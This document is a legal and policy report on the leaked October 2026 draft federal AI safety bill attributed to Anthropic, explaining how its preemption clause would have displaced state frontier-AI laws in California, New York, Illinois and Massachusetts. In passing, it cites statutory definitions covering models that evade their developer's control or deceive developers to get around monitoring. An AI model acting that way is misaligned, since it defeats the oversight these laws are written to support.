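# State-law preemption in Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill: the dispute of October 2026

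## The leak, and how federal law overrides state law

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, drafted a federal law on the safety of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) and gave it to a few offices in Congress. The draft would have overridden some of the AI safety laws that states had already passed. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The news outlet Politico published the text on 16 October 2026, and AI safety advocates spent the weekend attacking it, arguing that it would take away state protections for too little in return and make a dangerous model harder to stop. Within days Anthropic promised new wording on preemption, and in early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the original wording had been too broad.

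### How the draft became public

The draft grew out of the Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal that Anthropic released in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic then wanted existing state AI rules to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its own proposal.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, later explained how the Framework became a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes his statement at length. Cimino wrote that policymakers wanted to know what the proposal would look like as legislation, so Anthropic turned it into a bill and shared the text with a small number of congressional offices already working on the issue. The text did not contain everything the company hoped to see in law. Some ideas, such as those in an essay by Amodei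 on pacing frontier development, were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become policy language.

No member of Congress ever introduced the draft. A text cannot become law unless a senator or representative introduces it, which means formally putting it before their chamber. LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes a "discussion draft" as a text that nobody has introduced yet and that is meant to start a conversation and draw comments. LawAI was writing about a different document, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (a California Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Massachusetts Democrat) had negotiated over several months. That draft became the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July 2026. Anthropic's draft was a separate text, but the two are easy to confuse because critics constantly compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER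 Act.

Mowshowitz accepted that a company circulates the bill it is asking for, not its ideal law. But he worried that lawmakers would use the draft as a template or an anchor even though it had not been introduced, and he thought it was a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering it as late as September.

Politico published the confidential text on a Friday (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that the outside bodies meant to check AI companies would not need a licence and would therefore compete to offer the least demanding checks. On Sunday 18 October, Bloomberg published a statement from Anthropic that the bill represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework (*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety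 Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026).

By Monday the company had shifted on one point. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported that Cimino had called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Cimino said the aim was to bring it closer to what the Framework had intended. This was slightly at odds with the Sunday statement that the draft represented the Framework, unless the drafting had departed from the proposal on preemption in particular, which is roughly what Cimino went on to maintain. By Tuesday Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, was describing a company known for promoting safety that was now on the defensive.

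Amodei addressed the subject in a post on X in early December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation and summary in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic should not have presented the text as something close to a complete bill, and that its preemption provisions reached too far. He wrote that federal preemption should work mainly as a floor, not a ceiling.

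### How preemption works

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their own state's law conflicts. Congress can therefore override state law when it acts within its powers. Courts usually have to decide whether Congress meant to do so, and how far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for legislators, the Supreme Court treats the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone" and looks for it mainly in the statute's text and, to a lesser extent, its structure.

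Congress sometimes writes the override into the statute, which is called express preemption. The result then depends heavily on the exact words. The federal meat inspection law, for instance, forbids states from imposing requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that this law overrode California's stricter slaughterhouse rules, even though a slaughterhouse could have obeyed both.

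Small differences in wording can decide whether injured people can sue. The Court normally reads a ban on state "requirements" to include common law duties, which judges have developed in cases such as injury suits. But it read "a law or regulation" in the federal boat safety statute to cover only rules that a legislature or agency had enacted, so people injured in boating accidents kept their right to sue.

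Congress can also override state law without writing any such clause. In field preemption, a court concludes that federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress left no room for state rules. Courts have reached this conclusion about the registration of foreign nationals, nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. A state rule in one of these fields is invalid even if it is consistent with the federal scheme.

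Conflict preemption is narrower and has two forms. Under impossibility preemption, federal law overrides a state rule if a company cannot comply with both. The Supreme Court has interpreted "cannot" broadly, and has found compliance impossible even where the company could have asked federal regulators for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product. Under obstacle preemption, which the guide from Duke University (2022) also calls "frustration of purpose", federal law overrides a state rule if the company could obey both but obeying the state's would undermine what Congress was trying to achieve.

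A state defending an AI safety law would invoke the presumption against preemption. Under it, a court should not read a federal statute to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress made that purpose "clear and manifest". Protecting the public from serious harm is a traditional state function. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and that the Court suggested in 2016 that it does not apply where a statute contains an express preemption clause. Lower courts have since disagreed about how far that suggestion extends. Anthropic's bill contained such a clause, so it is safer to assume that the clause's wording will mostly determine which state laws are preempted.

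### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

A federal rule is a floor if it sets a minimum that states may exceed. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers is a floor, because a state law does not count as inconsistent with it merely because the state gives consumers more protection. A federal rule is a ceiling if states may not exceed it, as with the meat inspection law. The same federal standard can be either one, depending on the clause about state law that Congress attaches to it.

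A savings clause does the opposite of a preemption clause by listing state laws that the federal statute leaves in force. Some savings clauses protect whole categories of state law. Others provide only that complying with federal rules does not excuse a company from liability under state law, or that existing court remedies remain available.

Savings clauses protect less than they seem to, because federal law can still override a state law that the clause covers if the two conflict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a federal car safety statute with a savings clause for common law liability. Partly because of that clause, the Court held that the statute did not expressly override an injury suit against a carmaker. But it held that federal law overrode the suit by implication because the two conflicted, and that the savings clause did not make such a conflict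 harder to establish.

Suppose a state requires companies that train frontier models to report a serious safety incident within 24 hours. Congress then passes a law requiring a report to a federal agency within 72 hours. At nine on a Monday morning, a company discovers that an intruder has copied one of its models.

If the federal law is a floor, both duties apply. The company must report to the state by nine on Tuesday and to the federal agency by nine on Thursday. The state can still shorten its deadline to 12 hours next year. A neighbouring state that never passed a reporting law also benefits, because companies there now have to report to the federal agency within three days.

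If the federal law is a ceiling, the 24-hour rule is void and the company can legally wait until Thursday morning. The state may still have some power, because under two statutes worded like the meat inspection law, the Supreme Court has allowed states to keep rules that match the federal ones in substance and to attach remedies that federal law lacks. On that reading, the state could pass its own 72-hour rule and let injured people sue for damages when a company breaks it, but it could not require the report by Tuesday. If Congress had written a clause that displaced every state law on incident reporting, the state would lose the matching rule as well.

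If the federal law doesn't mention state law, the company might ask a court to strike down the 24-hour rule, and the court would have to consider the implied forms of preemption. Field preemption seems unlikely if the federal statute consists of a few reporting duties, but more plausible if it sets up a whole regulatory system for frontier AI. Impossibility preemption doesn't apply, because a company that reports to both governments within 24 hours complies with both laws. Obstacle preemption depends on why Congress chose 72 hours. If it wanted to make sure that nobody waited longer than that, a faster state deadline doesn't interfere with the federal purpose. If it wanted to give companies three days to investigate before they told anyone, or wanted one uniform procedure for the whole country, a 24-hour rule does interfere. A court could plausibly rule either way, and until one does, a cautious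 company will report within 24 hours.

A savings clause would exempt some state laws from the ceiling. If the clause preserved state laws on child safety, the state's 24-hour rule for stolen models would still be void, because it has nothing to do with children. A state rule about reporting harm that a chatbot does to a child would survive the express override, though after *Geier* a company could still argue that it conflicts with the federal scheme. Anthropic's draft was roughly similar. By Stanciuc's account, it would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws alone.

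### Why a weak federal rule makes an override costlier

A preemption clause that makes federal law a ceiling can improve or reduce safety, depending on what the federal law requires. In the stolen-model example, if the federal deadline were 30 days instead of 72 hours, a ceiling would let the company lawfully keep quiet for a month, in the strict state and everywhere else. If the federal law were a floor, the longer deadline would hardly matter to people in the strict state, because their officials would still hear about the theft on Tuesday. If the federal deadline were 12 hours, a ceiling would take away nothing the state was using, and everybody would get a faster report than before.

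A weak federal standard is a missed opportunity if it is only a floor, but as a ceiling it can leave people worse off than if Congress had done nothing. The extreme case is an override of state law with no federal rule to replace it. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) examines a real proposal of this kind, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Hung objects that the ban would have blocked existing and future state laws whatever their aims, not just those that conflicted with federal policy, and would have provided no substitute oversight.

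Even a modest national rule would cover states that have no law of their own and spare companies from tracking many different laws. The added coverage probably matters less for frontier AI, because the companies involved are few and operate nationally. A developer that must report to one strict state within 24 hours is already producing the report. A federal rule would also send a report to a federal agency, which may be able to do more about a stolen model than a state agency could.

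A weak ceiling can also become more harmful over time. States that keep their powers can respond when a new danger appears. Once federal law has displaced those powers, only Congress or a federal agency with the authority to tighten the rules can respond. Hashim argued that Anthropic's draft ruled out an agency response, since it never allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. That would leave only a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on the auditing of AI companies, told Hashim that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". The objection is especially strong for AI because a rule that looks adequate when it passes may fit the technology badly a year later.

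Anthropic did not dispute the general principle. Cimino wrote that since 2024 the company had supported overriding state AI safety law only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard", and that any override should be narrow. Mowshowitz replied that the draft did not contain such a standard.

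## What the leaked draft said about state law

Anthropic's draft would have preempted state laws on what AI developers must tell the public about the risks of their models, how outside bodies must evaluate those models, and which safety incidents developers must report. Federal duties on the same subjects would have replaced the state ones, while most other state laws that touch AI would have stayed in force. It is less certain whether states would have kept the power to stop a model altogether, though at least one close reader thought the draft removed that too.

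*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) gives the most detailed description of the document, based on a copy posted on LinkedIn on 19 October. The draft ran to 37 pages, each with a header marking it as a confidential discussion draft and attorney work product, last edited on 29 September. The findings section was empty, the bill had three alternative titles in brackets, and the penalties were provisional or blank. Anthropic's name appeared nowhere, so Rijo treated the authorship as unconfirmed. The company's own statements remove that doubt. TechCrunch reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Cimino also discussed its contents in public. The blanks make it more plausible that the preemption wording was also provisional, although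 the header suggests that lawyers had already worked on the text.

The evidence on preemption comes mostly from paraphrases of the clause by Rijo, Hashim, Stanciuc and Bot Mutiny (which relayed Politico's report). Their broad agreement is good evidence of which subjects the clause dealt with, but weaker evidence of how far it reached into each, because that depends on the exact wording.

### The subjects taken from the states

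Public disclosure was probably the biggest loss. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, notes that state bills on frontier AI, including those in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, centre on making developers adopt and publish a safety framework. This document explains how a developer evaluates catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The draft would also have required one, along with a transparency report for each new frontier model.

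Californians and New Yorkers would therefore have continued to see similar documents. Both states already require safety frameworks and "system cards", which describe a model's capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its June proposals. But neither state could have required more the following year. They might also have lost the power to enforce a rule identical to the federal one. Rijo's one-line summary, that states would lose the power to write their own rules on these questions, suggests this but doesn't establish it.

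Under the draft, a state could no longer have required a frontier developer to hire an outside evaluator, or decided who was qualified to be one. Developers would have reported incidents to the Commerce Department, within days according to Rijo, and a state could not have required a separate report. State officials would have had to learn about an incident from Commerce or the news, unless another provision gave them access to the federal reports.

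Hashim wrote that the draft would preempt laws "like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE and Illinois' SB 315", which suggests that it would override whole statutes, but Politico's list of subjects implies a narrower effect. SB 53, for example, protects whistleblowers as well as requiring disclosure, and Cimino wrote that the draft let states legislate on whistleblowing. If Cimino was right, a court would have struck down SB 53's rules on disclosure and incident reporting and left the whistleblower provisions in place. Hashim's shorthand is still fair in one respect, since the rules that would have been preempted are the main reason these laws exist.

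The draft defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, so the federal definition would have included models that California's law does not cover. The draft also contained a revenue test of $500 million, which Rijo described as part of a two-tier structure. Hashim wrote that the preempted laws were those that seek to govern "frontier AI", while Rijo wrote more loosely of state rules on AI developers. The difference could matter for smaller companies. If the clause had overridden state rules for developers too small to owe the main federal duties, those developers would have been unregulated on these subjects. Hashim's version makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a company can train a frontier model and still fall below the revenue threshold.

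### What the states would have kept

Every account that lists the surviving state laws includes child safety. Stanciuc added civil rights, and Rijo added privacy, consumer protection and laws on how companies use AI, presumably including rules for employers that screen job applicants with AI. Cimino, in the statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, added whistleblower laws and the state common law on liability. The lists are compatible, and each writer may have picked examples from a longer savings clause. Hashim wrote that the draft "explicitly carved out" child safety and other laws, which would protect those laws better than if the draft hadn't mentioned them.

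On state law, the leaked draft broadly follows Anthropic's June proposal, which called for "surgical" preemption that left states free to regulate everything outside the federal law's specific safety functions.

The draft required frontier developers to protect whistleblowers and, by Cimino's account, left state whistleblower laws in place. Federal protection would then have been a minimum, and an employee who reported a hidden danger could have relied on whichever law gave more protection.

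Because the draft keeps the common law on liability, people harmed by a model could still sue its developer in state court. Suppose a developer meets all its federal duties and releases a model, and an attacker uses it to disable a hospital's computers. The hospital sues, arguing that a careful company would have held the model back until it had better safeguards. Under the savings clause, the federal statute would not expressly bar the suit. After *Geier*, the developer could still argue that damages would conflict with the federal scheme. That argument looks weaker here than in *Geier*, where the Department of Transportation had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety equipment and the suit would have penalised one of the permitted choices. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have set no standard for a safe model, so a jury's verdict would not contradict a comparable federal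 decision.

Cimino also wrote that the draft favoured state powers where its text was ambiguous, but he did not quote it. If the draft contained an instruction to resolve ambiguity that way, it would have given the states something like the presumption against preemption, which courts might not otherwise have applied to this statute.

The instruction to resolve doubts in the state's favour would have helped most where a state law was arguably both preserved and preempted. For example, a state attorney general might sue a developer under a consumer protection statute for lying about its safety tests. Consumer protection is on the list of surviving laws, but the suit concerns what the company told the public about risk, which is one of the subjects the draft preempted. A court following the instruction would probably let the case go ahead. The instruction would not save a state law that plainly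 orders frontier developers to publish a risk report, because the preemption clause clearly covers it.

### Could a state still stop a model?

Under the draft, Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Politico quoted part of the accompanying provision. According to Bot Mutiny, the draft prohibited any other US "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This phrase seems to refer to the rest of the federal government. A state legislature is not a department, agency or officer, and neither is a state court in the ordinary sense. The phrase probably did not cover state officials, though Stanciuc's shorter version, that the draft barred "any other agency or official", could give that impression.

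Hashim reported that the draft would have barred state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and that the FRONTIER Act had no equivalent restriction. Hashim linked to the full draft but did not quote it on this point. Nathan Calvin of Encode concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model. The evidence for the bar on state suspension is therefore the interpretation of people who had the text. That interpretation deserves some weight, but it is less secure than the evidence for the bar on federal bodies, which was quoted.

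If Hashim read the draft correctly, it would have taken two powers from states when their reason for acting was catastrophic risk. A state legislature can currently pass a law that lets an official or a judge suspend a dangerous model. State courts can also issue injunctions (orders to stop doing something) under older doctrines such as public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large. Whether a judge would apply nuisance law to an AI model is an open question. A state court could presumably still have ordered a chatbot offline for harming children, since the draft would have preserved child safety laws.

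This seems to conflict with Cimino's claim that the draft preserved state common law on liability, because nuisance is part of the common law. Both accounts can be true if the draft kept lawsuits for compensation and removed only court orders that would stop a model. That compromise would be tolerable for most products but poor for a risk of mass casualties, because compensation comes after the harm that the law was supposed to prevent.

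Cimino promised to make it clearer that states would keep a role in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". A state regulating that capacity would require a developer to build and maintain a reliable off switch. California Governor Gavin Newsom had already set a deadline of 16 November for a study of a frontier AI "kill switch". The power to suspend a model is related but different, because it lets a state order the developer to use the switch. Cimino's remarks on preemption and on model blocking did not mention whether states could give that order.

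On 15 October, the day before the leak, Anthropic told Newsom in a letter that government officials should be able to seek court orders against the release of models that pose a "serious risk" to the public, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reported more specifically that Anthropic said California itself should be able to go to court. On Stanciuc's account, Anthropic was recommending to Newsom a power that its draft, in Hashim's reading, would have taken from him.

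The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wanted states to hold the power only until Congress created a federal version. The June proposal supports this explanation, since it opposed any preemption until Congress passed a law at least as strong as the proposal. The drafters may instead have written a broader bar than the company's policy staff intended, which would fit Cimino's admission that the wording was imprecise. Either way, the letter is a reason not to treat the reported bar as Anthropic's settled view of what states should be able to do.

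### What the federal government would have done instead

Commerce would have regulated frontier AI, but outside evaluators would have done most of the checking. According to Rijo, they would have assessed the large developers and their models every 180 days. Evaluators would have had to register with Commerce but would not have needed a licence. Hashim reported that they could certify themselves by declaring that they met the statute's requirements.

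The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to draft text quoted by Politico. That condition would forbid a bonus for a favourable report, but it would not by itself stop a developer from replacing the evaluator with a more lenient one six months later. Mowshowitz assumed that developers would choose their own evaluators.

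An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have had to tell Commerce within 72 hours. The risks enumerated in the draft were biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. According to Politico, the 72 hours began when the evaluator completed its assessment. If an evaluator discovered on 5 March that a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, but finished its assessment on 30 March, its report would be due on 2 April, four weeks after the discovery. A responsible evaluator would tell Commerce much sooner, but the deadline as reported would not have required it to.

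Some of the federal duties went beyond publishing and reporting. Hashim, who disliked the draft, said it had good provisions on company security and ways to handle containment failure (a model getting out of its developer's control) and automated AI research (AI systems building better AI systems). Hashim called these meaningful improvements over the FRONTIER Act but did not describe how they worked. Anthropic's June proposal gives some idea of what the company wanted on security. Under it, developers would protect their whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff, share the details with a government agency, and test their defences regularly.

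These additions probably strengthened the federal side of the exchange without taking any power from the states. Security is not among the three subjects that Politico listed as preempted, so a state could perhaps have kept setting stricter security rules. That is an inference from a short list, and a broadly worded clause could have preempted those rules too.

The federal side was weakest on standards. According to Hashim, Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The June proposal had called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, and suggested that policymakers could begin with a light touch and adapt as models became more capable. It also proposed fines tied to a company's global revenue, where the draft had blanks and bracketed figures. At least on evaluator standards, the draft was weaker than the framework Anthropic said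 it represented.

The draft did not let Commerce set qualifications for third-party evaluators, and preemption made this gap more serious because states could not have set them either. If an evaluator turned out to be incompetent, only Congress could have raised the standard for the next one. Cimino seems to have recognised the problem, since evaluator standards were the other area in which he promised to clarify the states' role. That change would have let states fill the gap, but Commerce would still have been unable to decide what counts as a safe model.

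The table compares what states could do in October 2026 with what the draft would have left them.

| Subject | State power before | State power under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure of risk | Could require safety frameworks and risk reports, as California and New York did | None; federal duties instead |
| Third-party evaluation | Could require it and set standards for evaluators | None in the leaked text; Cimino promised a role in standards |
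| Incident reporting | Could require reports to state officials | None; reports go to Commerce |
| Suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Could legislate for it; courts might order it under existing law | None, in Hashim's reading; no quoted text |
| A developer's ability to shut down a model | Could regulate it | Unclear; Cimino promised to clarify that states keep a role |
| Child safety, civil rights, privacy, consumer protection | Could regulate | Kept |
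| Whistleblower protection | Could regulate | Kept, according to Cimino, alongside a federal duty |
| Common-law liability | Courts could award damages | Kept, according to Cimino |

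## The state laws at stake

Commentators who warned that Anthropic's draft would override state law named SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Only California's law was in force when the draft leaked. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, so a federal override might have cancelled many rules before any company had to follow them. Massachusetts lawmakers were also negotiating a bill that would go further than any of the three.

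### What the three laws require

New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California. The core definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are nearly identical to those in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the enacted text. Each law covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

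All three laws deal only with catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

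Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics. These include the thresholds at which they would treat a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards they would then apply, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. None of the laws sets the thresholds or safeguards, so a developer can choose lenient ones and relax them later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But a developer that violates its current framework violates state law. This requirement is probably the most valuable part of the three statutes, because it gives legal force to promises that the major companies had been making voluntarily.

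Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report contains basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. Large developers also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

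The incident-reporting rules require developers to report only a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury or meets another part of the definition. Otherwise, the company in the earlier example, which discovered that an intruder had copied its model, would have nothing to report under any of these laws.

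None of the three laws lets a state official suspend a model because it is dangerous. CSIS traces mandatory shutdown capability to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and found that newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York had dropped it. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and business contacts. The penalty for these companies, which have revenue of at least $500 million, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. If the leaked draft barred states from suspending models, as Hashim reported, it would have ruled out a power that none of the three laws grants.

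The main differences between the laws are in their deadlines, penalties and outside checks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Effective | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
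| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual |
| Ownership filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
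| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who enforces the main duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that only the attorneys general can enforce the laws and that private lawsuits are not allowed. This is true of the main penalties, but the New York and Illinois agencies can also fine a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement, and a California employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue and recover legal fees.

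The main penalties in all three states also apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the civil penalty sections do not cover these developers. So even if the leaked draft had displaced state rules for companies too small to owe the main federal duties, the states would have lost few rules they could enforce with fines.

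### How New York and Illinois went beyond California

The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 never took effect in its original form. Hochul's signing memorandum complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she had agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the law with SB 53. They repealed and replaced the original article, so older descriptions of RAISE can be misleading.

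New York kept a rulemaking power that California and Illinois lack. Its new office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including the sharing of information after an incident. New York could therefore respond to some new dangers without waiting for its legislature, but the leaked draft would have removed much of that flexibility.

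Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. According to CSIS, California legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York dropped a similar one from RAISE after fierce opposition. Illinois's SB 315 passed a year later with its audit requirement. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously despite opposition from tech trade groups, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

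The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not test the model. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

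The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, but its requirements for a safety framework and annual audits do not begin until 1 January 2028. During 2027 it will mainly require transparency reports, incident reports, ownership filings and whistleblower protections.

All three states had already provided for a federal law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead, and breaking it counts as breaking SB 53. New York has a similar arrangement but requires copies of the federal reports. Illinois requires its agency to designate qualifying federal laws, but a federal law qualifies only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

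These clauses weaken the argument that state incident-reporting rules should be preempted to spare companies duplicate work. If Congress passed a strict reporting rule as a floor, a company could satisfy California by reporting only to the federal government, as long as the state agreed that the federal rule was strict enough. Under preemption, the state would no longer make that decision. Preemption would save companies more work on published frameworks and transparency reports than on incident reports, because California's and New York's clauses cover only incident reports.

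### Massachusetts and other pending bills

Under the version of the Massachusetts proposal that the state Senate passed, independent evaluations would take place every four months. Some accounts incorrectly give the interval as six months.

An earlier Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, left outside evaluation optional, according to CSIS. In July 2026 state senators put frontier AI rules into a large economic development bill and then strengthened them with amendment 471, which the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) sets out in full. Under the amendment, a large developer would have to publish a report on the risks of its models and update it at least every 180 days. It would also have to hire outsiders to evaluate the models at least every 120 days and an auditor to check its compliance with most of the other rules every year. The Massachusetts Senate's press release on the vote, *Economic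 Development Bill* (2026), also gives the interval for independent testing as four months.

The six-month figure probably comes from the risk report, which the developer writes itself. It could also come from a federal proposal. Anthropic's draft set a 180-day interval for outside evaluations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes outside audits every six months in the Great American AI Act discussion draft.

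The Massachusetts evaluations could be more frequent than every four months, because a developer must also engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. Suppose a developer publishes a report on 1 March 2027 and is evaluated on 31 March. The 120-day limit requires another evaluation by 29 July. The next risk report is due on 28 August, and the developer must engage an evaluator again by 27 September. That means about four evaluations a year, unless the developer publishes its risk reports more often to align the two schedules. Anthropic's draft would have required about two a year.

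The evaluator's job would be quite different from an Illinois auditor's. It would have access to the developer's most capable models, and would assess how dangerous the models are and how far they could automate AI research. It would also have to state whether it disagreed with anything in the developer's risk report. It would publish its findings, subject to redactions, within 30 days of delivering them.

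Massachusetts would also require evaluators to certify their independence to the attorney general and disclose their funding sources. The attorney general would publish standards for evaluators' qualifications and explore a licensing system, and could rate evaluators on the rigour of their work. Critics of Anthropic's draft objected that Commerce could not do most of this, and the draft would have stopped Massachusetts from doing it too. If the Massachusetts bill passes, it will be the most important state law that the draft would have displaced. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described the bill as an attempt to set the most stringent state safeguards in the country.

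Whether it will pass is unclear. The Senate approved the package just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had already passed a version with no frontier AI rules, and a committee of three senators and three representatives has been trying to reconcile the two since 30 July. The end of July used to be effectively the deadline, but according to Healy's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026), new rules let lawmakers vote on such compromises later.

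*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reported that the talks were still stuck on 3 December. The House budget chair, Aaron Michlewitz, said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 of the bills in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic. The session ends on 5 January 2027, and unfinished bills do not carry over. Even if lawmakers reach a deal on the rest of the package, they could drop the AI rules because the House never voted for them. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with other big tech firms over the evaluations.

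Two other states had considered similar measures. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require outside audits, but CSIS judged in mid-2026 that it was not close to final approval. Virginia considered licensing independent verification bodies but chose to study the idea instead. The Future of Privacy Forum says the state enacted the study as SB 384.

Amodei has also named Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana as states where Anthropic backed bills stronger than SB 53. Morrison Foerster counted Illinois as the third state to enact a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York, so none of the four had one by July 2026. CSIS's comparison of six state bills includes none from these states, so the claim that the bills were stronger rests on Amodei's description. The bills may show what Anthropic was willing to support, but they do not add to the comprehensive frontier laws that the draft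 would have overridden.

### SB 53, provision by provision

The text of SB 53 makes a partial override more likely than a total one. If a court strikes down one provision, the others remain in force as long as they can work without it. The Act also does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". A court would therefore have compared each of its duties with the subjects that the leaked draft reportedly took from the states, namely public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

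| SB 53 provision | Likely result under the leaked draft |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Displaced |
| Follow the published framework | Probably displaced |
| Publish a transparency report for each new model | Displaced |
| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Uncertain |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Uncertain |
| Report critical safety incidents | Displaced |
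| State channel for incident reports from the public | Survives |
| Annual state reviews and reports | Survive, with much less to cover |
| Civil penalties | Survive only for duties that survive |
| Plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute | Survives |
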